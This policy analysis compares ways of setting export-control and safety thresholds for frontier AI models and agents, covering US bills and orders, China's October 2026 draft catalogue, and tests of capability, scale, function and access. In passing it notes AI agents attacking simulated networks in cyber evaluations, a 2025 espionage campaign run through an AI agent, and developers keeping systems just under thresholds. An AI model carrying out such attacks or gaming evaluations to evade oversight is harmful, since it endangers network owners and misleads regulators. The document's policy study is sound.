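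Hoefer doubts that agencies have the technical skill to make incremental judgements at the frontier, but there is some evidence that they are acquiring it. CAISI already tests the leading companies' models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and in July it helped to assess Kimi K3 against American models. Hoefer's stronger objection is that no published standard links test results to restrictions. If CAISI reported that a model completes an attack in seven attempts out of ten, neither the developer nor the licensing office would know what restriction, if any, should follow.

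### A voluntary process backed by a threat

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order told agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement with developers. Under it, developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who get it early. Agencies had until August to set up a formal process to assess models' cyber capabilities. The trigger is a model's ability in that one field, and developers cannot run the tests in advance because they are classified.

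One developer was already following this pattern by 26 June. Mayer Brown reports that the developer showed the government its new models and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group whose members it had disclosed to officials. The company called this a short-term step until there was a "repeatable process for future model releases".

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June order thus gave the voluntary process a penalty that its terms do not mention. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but he also told a Republican member that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce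 could instead publish a temporary list entry with technical parameters, so that every developer would know which parameters mattered.

### How three bills define the systems they cover

Three bills in Congress would write federal oversight of frontier AI into law. They are safety bills, not export controls, but each must define which systems it covers.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill's subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". "Advanced" could refer to scale or to general ability, and "dangerous" suggests particular functions. The phrase states a purpose, but a developer could not use it to classify a model.

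The SAFE AI Act's bipartisan sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier models" and "the most powerful AI systems" without giving a measure for either. It is more specific about the bill's emergency power, which would let the government stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". That test depends on capability and circumstances, not on size or autonomy.

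The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which six members from both parties introduced in July, defines a frontier model by scale. The model must be general-purpose and trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its main training run and another 4 × 10²⁵ afterwards would qualify, although neither stage would on its own. The computation an agent uses while it works does not count.

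A developer's obligations then depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out a "large" tier for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, and a "very large" tier that starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

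Capability and autonomy matter only after a model has passed the compute threshold. A large developer must then assess whether the model could pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, escaping human control, or engaging in harmful conduct, such as a cyber-attack, "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". That last phrase is the closest any of the three comes to an action test, but it doesn't apply to a smaller model, no matter how well that model can attack a network by itself.

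The definition of catastrophic risk also contains a version of Hoefer's incremental test. It excludes information only if the public can already get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could defend its product by pointing to a textbook but not, as Anthropic did in June, to a rival's chatbot. This stops companies from avoiding responsibility by citing one another, but an answer that every open-weight model gives freely could still count against a new model.

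The bill would require officials to review the compute threshold at least every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill would only let officials raise it by regulation, not lower it.

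## China's draft list of October 2026, which sets thresholds for agents

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry published a draft, Announcement No. 48, that sets numerical thresholds for what an agent can do (商务部, 2026). The draft names no products, whereas Howard Lutnick's letter named two and set no threshold. It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those whose export China forbids or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

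### A catalogue separate from the dual-use lists

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says China lists what it controls in three main documents: two dual-use lists and this catalogue. The catalogue has one part for technologies that nobody may export and a much longer part for restricted ones. An entry's code ends in J (for *jinzhi*, forbidden) or X (for *xianzhi*, restricted).

According to the notice that introduced the 2023 edition, dual-use technologies fall under the export-control system instead. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, also distinguishes between a licence under the catalogue and a dual-use licence in a December 2025 guide. Strictly speaking, the draft therefore does not classify agents as dual-use. It is relevant here because it deals with the same problem of how to decide from measurements whether an AI system needs permission to leave the country.

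The catalogue also has a wider purpose than a dual-use list. The ministry's spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason for the AI entries, but also promised to remove technologies once they were no longer advanced, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which reprints the ministry's answers. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts spoke of stopping core technologies from flowing out of the country. The draft does not separate these two aims, although protecting an industrial lead may require a different threshold from keeping dangerous tools away from attackers.

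### Models: size or rank

The announcement leaves the numbers to an annex. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, sets them out. The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of compute, the figure in the US rules
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

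The parameter condition is much easier to meet than the compute condition. China's draft would restrict the hypothetical sparse model described earlier because it has 2 trillion parameters. To reach 10²⁶ operations, its developer would have to train it on about 333 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as in that example.

荣 names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, too few to meet the size condition, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten, so a measure of capability would include it.

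Rank is an odd basis for a licensing rule because it changes when other companies release models. Suppose a closed Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters ranks tenth. If an American company releases two better models, the Chinese model falls to twelfth and its developer no longer needs a licence, although the model's capabilities haven't changed. The result also depends on which ranking is used. Epoch AI's general index and its software scores put the two leading American models in opposite orders, and a model near tenth place could easily be in the top ten on one ranking but not on another.

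The draft also restricts models trained on China's "important data" and forbids the export of those trained on its "core data", the more sensitive grade. These two conditions address the risk that a model could leak its training data, and they don't depend on the model's size or ability.

### What an agent has to score

Agents have their own entry, 266505X. According to 荣, it restricts three techniques and applies when an agent meets all the figures in any one row below.

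| Technique | Scale of the work | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | 80% accuracy in breaking it down, 90% success on subtasks |
| Coordination | At least 60 agents working at once | Takes at most twice a single agent's time, 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, 90% success when combining three or more |

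The planning figures are less demanding than they look. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of 20 independent subtasks would finish the whole chain about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To finish 90% of chains, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each subtask (the twentieth root of 0.9).

Real failures are rarely independent, and the same 90% can describe very different agents:

| How the failures fall in 20-subtask jobs | First-attempt success on subtasks | Whole jobs finished |
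|---|---|---|
| Exactly two in every job | 90% | 0% |
| Independently, with no second attempt | 90% | 12% |
| Independently, with one retry after each failure | 90% | 82% |
| All of them in one job out of ten | 90% | 90% |

In the third row, the agent notices each failure and tries again with the same chance of success, which raises its success on each subtask to 99%. An evaluator who counted only first attempts would still record 90%. The ability to recover from errors is a large part of what makes an agent useful to an employer or an intruder, but a subtask score can leave it out.

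The number of subtasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. The server update in the opening example has about five steps if the evaluator counts as a manager would, and about forty if each command counts as a step. Suppose one agent divides a job into 20 pieces and succeeds at 90% of them, while another divides the same job into 10 larger pieces and succeeds at 97%. If success on each piece is independent of the others, the second agent finishes the job 74% of the time, about six times as often as the first, yet only the first meets the threshold. A developer could keep an agent below the threshold, without making it less capable, by having it plan in larger steps.

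"Decomposition accuracy" could have at least two meanings. It could be the share of jobs for which the entire plan is right, or the share of subtasks that belong in the plan. Under the second meaning, an agent would pass even if four out of twenty subtasks in every plan were wrong.

The time limit for coordination is just as hard to interpret. It makes more sense if each agent has its own job than if they all share one. Sixty agents that finish 60 one-hour jobs in two hours do 30 times as much as a single agent could in that time, which would matter to a company and to anyone attacking many targets at once. But if 60 agents take two hours to finish one job that a single agent finishes in an hour, they have used 120 agent-hours to do worse than one agent alone, which is hardly an ability worth protecting.

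The two 90% figures for tool use do not fit together well. An agent that chooses the right tool 90% of the time would make three correct choices in a row only about 73% of the time if the choices were independent. To succeed 90% of the time with three tools, it would have to choose correctly about 96.5% of the time, even if it then used every tool perfectly. The requirement for combined use is therefore the stricter one. The count of 200 tools adds less difficulty than it seems to, because the difficulty depends on how similar the tools are. Choosing among a dozen tools that search slightly different databases is harder than picking a calculator from a list of 200 unrelated tools.

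### Which tasks, which scaffold and who measures

In 2025 the ministries added an entry on battery materials to the same catalogue, and it is a good example of a complete threshold. It restricts technology for making lithium iron phosphate powder that reaches a density of 2.58 grams per cubic centimetre under a stated pressure and stores at least 160 milliampere-hours per gram at a stated rate of discharge. A laboratory can reproduce these tests. The conditions matter as much as the numbers. The draft entry and the later text use the same density but different pressures, 300 megapascals in one and 220 in the other. Powder packs more tightly under higher pressure, so more producers would reach 2.58 at 300 megapascals than at 220.

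An agent's result depends on the set of tasks, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the token budget. 荣's account of the agent entry specifies none of these. AISI's cyber tests showed that the budget alone can change a result severalfold. An exporter who wanted to stay under the 90% threshold could choose harder tasks or a smaller budget and still report the result honestly.

The catalogue also controls technology rather than finished products, which makes the choice of scaffold especially awkward. Suppose Alibaba licenses the planning code from one of its agents to a firm in Jakarta, without a model. The code might handle 30 subtasks at 95% with Kimi K3, but only 8 subtasks at 70% with a small model. The customer can download Kimi K3 for free, so testing the code with the best public model would give the most realistic result. But that result would change each time somebody published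 a better model, and code that Alibaba had exported legally in March could need a licence in June.

While the draft is pending, the ministry requires exporters to register exports of the listed technologies. It expects them to do their own measuring and decide whether their technology is on the list. They can consult officials if they have difficulty.

China has begun to build institutions that could eventually test agents. *智能体互联首套国家级标准体系发布，AI进入“协同时代”* (祝, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 China published its first national standards for connecting agents to one another. The standards cover how an agent proves its identity, describes its abilities, finds other agents and calls tools. They could help settle what counts as a tool or as a separate agent. As 祝 describes them, however, they are meant to make agents compatible and include no method for scoring whether a plan is correct. Ao Li, a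 vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, said in November that links between agents from different companies were still in technical trials, according to Science and Technology Daily. A regulator that wanted to test 60 agents from several suppliers working together would have little established practice to draw on.

### Whether ordinary products already pass

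荣 expects the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu to be at risk of restriction if their makers transfer the technology abroad or install it there. That seems right, given how many subagents American and Chinese products can run. OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra run up to 64 subagents in its cyber tests, more than the 60 in the draft. Moonshot advertised Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 as able to direct up to 100 subagents and finish work several times faster than a single agent. Neither figure shows that the agents would reach 85% consistency, a term whose meaning is still unclear, but ordinary customers could use agents at this scale nine months before the draft appeared.

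The evidence on tool use is less direct, because GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on τ²-bench involved far fewer than 200 tools. But supporting 200 tools now mostly means connecting the agent to them, since common protocols let an agent use any service that follows them. On planning, an agent that can complete a software project that takes a working week must handle far more than 20 steps, however the steps are counted.

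An agent falls under the entry if it meets the threshold for any one technique, and most leading commercial agents probably do. The draft would then cover an agent that processes invoices through 200 accounting tools, but could miss one that broke into a network with six well-chosen programs and a 15-part plan. A planning threshold of 20 subtasks might not have covered the 2025 espionage campaign either, since people did the long-term planning.

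### Real-time control of many units

To fall under entry 266505X, a system must meet all three of its conditions. It must plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least 10 agents at once. It must make complex decisions in a changing situation within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units. It must also beat 90% of humans on a standard benchmark of strategic games.

These conditions describe something much closer to a weapon, because a system that directs ten or more units in real time against an opponent could control a group of drones. 荣 reads the conditions as aimed at advanced defence technology. They would exclude office agents, which often take seconds or minutes per step. The time limit is also easier to check than decomposition accuracy, because an engineer can measure 200 milliseconds once the hardware is fixed.

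The game condition is weaker. 荣 notes that game-playing systems from Tencent, NetEase and the start-up 启元世界 already beat more than 99% of top human players at *Honor of Kings* or *StarCraft II*. In 荣's reading, companies could export the games freely but not the decision engines behind them. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of ranked *StarCraft II* players in 2019, and the company published the method in *Nature*, so the 90% threshold was low even by 2019 standards. Read literally, the conditions might even cover a free chess program, which looks more than 20 moves ahead, replies in a fraction of a second, commands 16 pieces and beats nearly all human players. The wording about complex, changing situations presumably excludes chess, but customs officials would need a definition to apply it.

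Even so, requiring a system to meet several conditions at once separates dangerous systems from harmless ones better than the list of office skills does. Autonomy counts only when combined with speed and control over many units, much as the older drone entry requires both independent flight and a spray tank.

### The bans and the hacking entries

The draft bans the export of any agent that meets the thresholds in 266505X and is specially or mainly for use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, such as one built for an air-defence headquarters. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, describes the ban in similar terms. Other agents that meet the thresholds need an export licence.

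Adding the purpose partly solves the over-coverage problem, since an invoice agent is not built mainly for air defence. But it brings back the difficulty with "specially designed" items, because a general agent that an army buys off the shelf is not mainly for defence either. The ban also requires high performance, so an agent built for a command post that handled 15 subtasks, ran alone and used 50 tools would not be covered. Officials might still stop that export under the dual-use lists or military rules.

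Two other entries deal with hacking. 谢 and 黄 report that one forbids the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the other restricts the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. Mutating code means rewriting a harmful program so that security software no longer recognises it. The ministry's reason is that somebody could use such technology to attack infrastructure, defence or government systems, or to get past their security.

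The difference in treatment is sensible. Defenders have little reason to buy a tool that disguises malicious code, apart from testing their own detection, but they need tools that find flaws. A licence requirement still allows trade in those tools. It would also slow down a Chinese security company that wanted to give its flaw-finding system to a foreign partner, the kind of exchange that Wassenaar members had to protect with exemptions in 2017. The spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. On that reading, a researcher in Shanghai could report a flaw in PHP to its maintainers abroad without a licence, because the report would be a product of the technology. The spokesperson did not discuss that case.

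These entries describe the danger more directly than a count of subtasks does. A general action test cannot replace them, because an agent could be very good at rewriting malicious code while using only one or two tools.

### What can leave without a licence

The draft does not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Developers who want to publish something new would get an automatic licence or similar treatment, which the ministry says would let them export almost as soon as they file. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore face little practical restriction despite meeting the thresholds. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, is not exempt. The most capable open agent, which a foreign army could download and modify freely, is thus easier to export than a weaker closed one, as was true under the American diffusion rule.

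In July the ministry reportedly discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Trivium China, a research firm, described Beijing as moving to limit the spread of its open-source models. The draft is much less restrictive than these reports suggested. The ministry says it took account of the main companies' views, but it does not say which parts changed as a result.

The spokesperson also said that companies may offer restricted models to foreigners through programming interfaces, apps, web pages and online software, or as lightweight versions on a user's device, without falling under the controls on large-model technology. Installing a restricted technology abroad, however, counts as an export, though a company that installs it on its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence.

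Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur wants a Chinese agent to reconcile its accounts. If the bank uses the agent through a web page, the supplier needs no licence, assuming officials treat agents like the models in the spokesperson's answer. If the supplier installs the whole system on the bank's own servers, it needs a licence, even though the agent takes the same actions. The draft therefore uses an agent's abilities to decide who may receive the technology, but does not restrict who may use it remotely. Lutnick's June order did restrict use, so unlike the Chinese draft, it would have hindered a group like GTG-1002, which worked through customer accounts.

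### Manus and the fear of losing a company

According to 荣, the case behind the draft was Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an agent built in China. Manus attracted great attention in spring 2025, and that summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, and Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that the deal was over and that it was independent again.

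Manus shows why a government might want a rule for agents separate from its rule for models. The company built its product largely on other firms' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and much of its value lay in the scaffold and the people who knew how to improve it. A limit on training compute would not have applied to it. But officials blocked the sale based on who was buying the company, without any agent benchmark, and nothing in 荣's account suggests they thought Manus was dangerous in the way a hacking tool is.

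Under the interim registration rules, an exporter must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, and also when a foreign party becomes the owner or controller of the technology's Chinese owner. The requirement also covers exports already under way. If a company like Manus came under foreign control in the future, that change alone would bring it under the rules, provided its agent met one of the thresholds.

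China's domestic rules instead sort agents by where people use them and what harm could follow. Three agencies issued these guidelines on 8 May, just over two weeks after the Manus decision, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the text. In sensitive sectors, officials decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, companies mainly assess themselves. Users must keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines set no minimum number of subtasks or tools, so an agent that coordinates 60 copies of itself to plan holidays could face light rules at home and still need an export licence. Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that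 Beijing also aims for 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027.

### Reactions, and the draft after 15 November

Most outside comment was about trade. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who stressed that the registration duty applied at once and that a control is usually not a ban. The trade specialist Wendy Cutler thought the United States might soon retaliate. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said registration could affect investments and intellectual-property deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that the draft could be seen as a response to Western sovereignty requirements for technology. 荣 calls such lists a source of bargaining power in international talks on AI. None of them examined whether an agent's subtask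 success can be measured reliably, which will matter more to a company filling in the form.

The public could comment on the thresholds until 15 November. The list was still a draft at the beginning of December, and the registration duty continues until a final version takes effect.

Earlier revisions suggest that the draft's thresholds may change. The ministries published a draft of the catalogue in late 2022 and the final version in December 2023. The law firm Han Kun found that they had narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technologies after hearing from industry, and that the catalogue as a whole had shrunk from 164 entries to 134. The battery entry took about six months to finalize, from January to July 2025, and its test conditions changed during that time. A delay that long matters more for agents than for battery powder. If the length of task that agents can complete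 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best agents will manage tasks about three times as long after six months and ten times as long after a year, while the draft's threshold will still be 20 subtasks.

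## The proposed tests compared

China's draft combines size limits, scores for agents and bans on particular functions. Most other proposals rely mainly on one of five approaches: a general action test, a scale limit followed by capability tests, control-list entries for particular functions, controls on users and access, or rules for developers instead of models. Many of their advocates were writing about safety law, so their arguments only partly carry over to exports. A safety regulator can go back to a company every month, but a licensing officer usually gets only one decision before the item leaves the country.

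### A general action test

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a legal argument for treating action as the dividing line. If an AI only analyses and presents information, a person still decides what to do with it, and responsibility stays where it was. Responsibility is harder to assign when the AI can decide and act without approval. The user of an agent has "goal autonomy", the choice of what to achieve, while the agent has "solution autonomy", the choice of how to achieve it. In the server example, the employee chose the update and the agent chose to delete last week's backup.

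*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists four properties that increase an agent's risks: it calls tools by itself, plans over many steps, interacts with its environment and adapts as it works. A legislator could build an action test from these. However, the EU's AI Act deliberately leaves "agent" undefined because it regulates AI systems whatever their architecture, and its definition of a system allows for "varying levels of autonomy". Although a safety law can leave the level of autonomy open, an export rule would have to specify it so that exporters know whether their system is controlled.

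The main objection is that these properties apply to an AI agent that books travel as well as to one that breaks into computer systems. Unpredictable behaviour is also mostly a problem for whoever uses the agent. It is a good reason to make a company liable when its agent deletes a backup, but a weak reason to stop a foreign company from buying the agent.

### Scale first, then evaluation

Heim and Koessler wanted governments to use compute only to pick out models for closer study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) also recommends compute as an inexpensive first filter, to be combined with other measures. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports it as a "pre-screen" but notes that it does not cover anything that happens after training.

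A scale filter also removes much of developers' incentive to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because it bases the duty to test on compute rather than on earlier test results. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that this incentive arises when a law covers only models known to have such abilities.

But nobody tests a model that falls below the filter. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a trained model, and using extra compute at run time. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics in 2024, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

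Counting the operations used to train a model requires more rules than it seems to. Suppose a training run needs 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but a fault forces the developer to repeat a fifth of it. The chips have then done 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model is above the American threshold of 10²⁶ only if repeated work counts. Deciding what to count would be harder for a model that keeps learning after release, because all the compute its customers use might count as training.

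*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would replace compute with relative performance. It would count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its scores on a wide range of tests were no more than a year behind the best. This definition would cover small models that perform well, and it would also cover scaffolds because it applies to systems. But officials would have to run benchmarks on a model to decide whether to evaluate it, and a dangerous model would stop counting as frontier AI once it was more than a year behind.

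### Entries for particular functions

SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann proposes new control-list entries for sensitive AI technologies. These would include parameters for the related software and technology, which would make models and training data easier to classify. In *The LLM Mirage*, Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie go further and explain how a government could turn their effects-based definition of weaponization into tests.

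Each test would specify its data, measure of success, conditions and hardware. In a chemical test, a model would have to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, since describing a known nerve agent shows only knowledge. A cyber test would measure how quickly and how often a model produced working attacks, with and without access to the source code. A military test might measure how well a model recognised targets when its sensors were failing. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, would design the tests and run them on isolated government computers, and officials would update export thresholds when the results changed.

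This tests for danger more directly than compute or the number of steps in a plan. However, Gupta and Reddie would require anyone exporting advanced capabilities to show that these do not materially increase risk, and the maker of a general model could hardly prove that no prompt will ever produce a working attack. The Juliet Test Suite, which they suggest for cyber tests, is also a poor basis for a legal test because it is a public collection of small programs with planted flaws, and a model may have seen the answers in training.

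Such entries can also cover defenders' work, as the older entries for hacking tools did. Governments may also need years to agree on the wording.

The United States has a faster procedure. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that once the government has identified the technical parameters that concern it, the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish them under classification 0Y521, a temporary category for items that no existing entry describes. The Y stands for the kind of item, so software goes under 0D521. An entry lasts a year, and the Bureau can normally extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked its partners to adopt the same control.

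The Bureau has already used the category for AI. In January 2020 it listed software specially designed to train neural networks to find objects in satellite images, and required a licence to export it to any country except Canada. The entry described what the software did and contained no limit on compute or parameters.

A 0Y521 entry for cyber abilities would be nearly as quick as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and every developer could read it. Its automatic expiry also suits a fast-changing technology. But the government would have to publish criteria like those it has chosen to keep classified under the June executive order. Developers could then train a model to score just below them, and foreign companies outside US jurisdiction could ignore the entry until their own governments adopted it.

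### Controls on users, uses and access

The argument for looking at the customer predates AI. Green (2025), in *Dual-Use Export Classifications*, cites weather satellites, which increasingly carry infrared sensors that see through cloud and smoke. Military night-vision satellites use the same sensors, so exporters of both face the same application process, even if the buyer is dealing with a natural disaster and cannot wait 40 to 90 days. Green wants lighter rules for satellites whose design limits them to civilian use. The maker of a general AI agent usually can't show that its product is limited in this way, though a satellite maker may be able to.

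*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing rules specify what developers must do as models improve but give little guidance on who may have access to the improved abilities. It proposes access tiers based on the thresholds and evaluations companies already use. OpenAI's two levels of access to GPT-6 Astra work similarly. Such an access rule still needs a capability test, because someone has to decide which abilities to restrict.

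US chip policy has moved in this direction. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau formally removed entry 4E091, the control on model weights, and in the same rule added a control that depends on the customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

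That cluster is small for training a frontier model but large for running an agent. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, 760 such chips running a model with 50 billion active parameters could process about 65 billion tokens a day, enough for about 650 attempts at AISI's simulated network, each with the largest token budget AISI used. A customer just under the threshold could therefore still attack many networks.

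Companies and outside observers have objected to how the US government has controlled access to models. In June, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI complied but objected to making such vetting the long-term norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Recorded Future, a security company, complains in *The Shift* that officials never identified a threshold that made Claude Fable 5 riskier than similar models, and notes that all language models can help with malicious cyber operations in some form. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that classified thresholds remove the question of access from open politics.

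Published criteria would answer the complaints about secrecy, but not the concern raised in Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), which expects different countries to receive different versions of the same American systems. Allies might then prefer a weaker model they controlled to a stronger one that Washington could downgrade. Like other catch-all controls, the approach is also vulnerable to users who lie about who they are, as the espionage group did in 2025 when it posed as a security firm.

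### Rules for developers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate companies by their spending rather than classify models. Their law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It might require disclosure, risk procedures or outside audits. Spending is easier to track than capability, and a company cannot easily hide it by splitting itself up, because courts and bank regulators have long experience treating linked companies as one.

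They compare AI companies to banks. Governments regulate many banks as institutions because their products change constantly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Governments regulate medicines one at a time because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous when its maker behaves badly.

The comparison suggests limits to the proposal for export control. A model that customers use over the internet is like a bank account, because its safety depends every day on the company's filters and checks. Exported weights are more like the pill, because nothing the developer does later can make them safer, although a buyer can make them more dangerous by adding tools. Rules for developers therefore suit remote access much better than they suit exported weights.

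They also cover dangers that a list of models misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with two models, a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. Each might fall below a threshold by itself, but a user with both could combine them. A company might also fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign rival build its own frontier model.

The proposal has gained some support. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reports that three states have laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation.

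Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier became highly dangerous, and that they have no very good answer to this. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, in a paper mainly from Google DeepMind (*Position*, 2026), add that such rules may favour established companies and become box-ticking. Even with a perfect rule for developers, a licensing officer would still not know which files may go to which country.

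### Three invented products

The three products below illustrate how the tests differ. Each could help someone do serious harm, though most of its customers are harmless.

- The chatbot is a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its developer spends several billion dollars a year on AI and offers the model only in a chat window, without tools. It can explain why a virology experiment failed better than most virologists can.
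- The open agent is built on downloadable weights with 20 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens (2.4 × 10²⁴ operations). Its developer spends $200 million a year. In a free public scaffold, the model completes tasks that take a person two days, including breaking into weakly defended networks.
- The flaw-finder has 3 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10²² operations to train. It reads source code and points out likely security flaws, some of them previously unknown, but runs no commands. A small security firm sells copies of it.

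The table is based on an action test set at eight hours of human work, a scale filter set at 10²⁵ operations, and a control-list entry for tools "specially designed" to find software flaws.

| Design | Chatbot | Open agent | Flaw-finder | Wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General action test | Missed as sold, perhaps caught if testers add tools | Caught if testers use the scaffold | Missed | Office agents that can work for a day |
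| Scale filter, then evaluation | Caught if the evaluation covers biological advice | Missed | Missed | Few products, but harmless large models must take the tests |
| Function-specific entry | Missed | Missed | Caught | Defenders' tools, unless exempt |
| Control by user and access | Caught for customers the seller can identify as risky | Missed once public | Caught for buyers the seller can identify as risky | Honest customers in restricted countries |
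| Rules for developers | Developer covered | Missed | Missed | Harmless models from large companies |

Listing the chatbot would not by itself stop a dangerous answer from going abroad, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. A government would also have to treat either remote access or the answer as an export. Just Security thinks existing law can cover some answers, but notes that it was designed for separate transfers between known parties, not for unlimited answers to anonymous users.

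What the function-specific entry covers depends heavily on its wording. If it applied to any model "capable of" finding software flaws, it would probably cover all three products. It would also cover almost every good coding model, since finding faults in code is part of programming.

A scale filter and a function-specific entry together would list the chatbot and the flaw-finder but miss the open agent. Only the action test has a reasonable chance of catching the open agent. To use it, officials would have to test models well below the scale filter, which far outnumber those above it. They would also have to overcome two problems that affect any action test.

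### When the buyer adds the tools

The developer of the open agent publishes the weights, and someone else supplies the scaffold. An official who tested only the weights would find a model that answers questions and would miss what it can do with the scaffold. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies the same gap in EU law, where legal duties do not increase when someone gives an agent new tools or permissions, even though its risks often do.

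Goemans and colleagues call improvements of this kind "non-model gains" and distinguish three sources, including extra compute at run time and the system around the model. With a new method for using extra run-time compute, a Qwen model of only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. Google's Big Sleep, which Goemans and colleagues describe as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day vulnerability, combined a model with a code browser and a debugger.

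The third source is restricted assets, such as classified data or undisclosed software flaws. This source should worry export officials most, because a foreign military may have assets that no evaluator can reproduce. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

The usual reply is to test every model using the best available methods for drawing out its capabilities. Nobody can find the absolute limit of what a model can do, so Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. An export law might specify five engineers, three months and any publicly available tool.

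Computing would cost much less than the labour. Trying 20 scaffolds ten times each on AISI's network range would cost $17,000, at the $85 an attempt that AISI calculated for Claude Opus 4.6. The engineers would spend 15 person-months on each model, so a licensing office that tested 20 models a year would need 25 of them full time. Exporters would wait three months, while the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. Many models would also need a licence because of what a skilled team could do with them, although most buyers have no such team.

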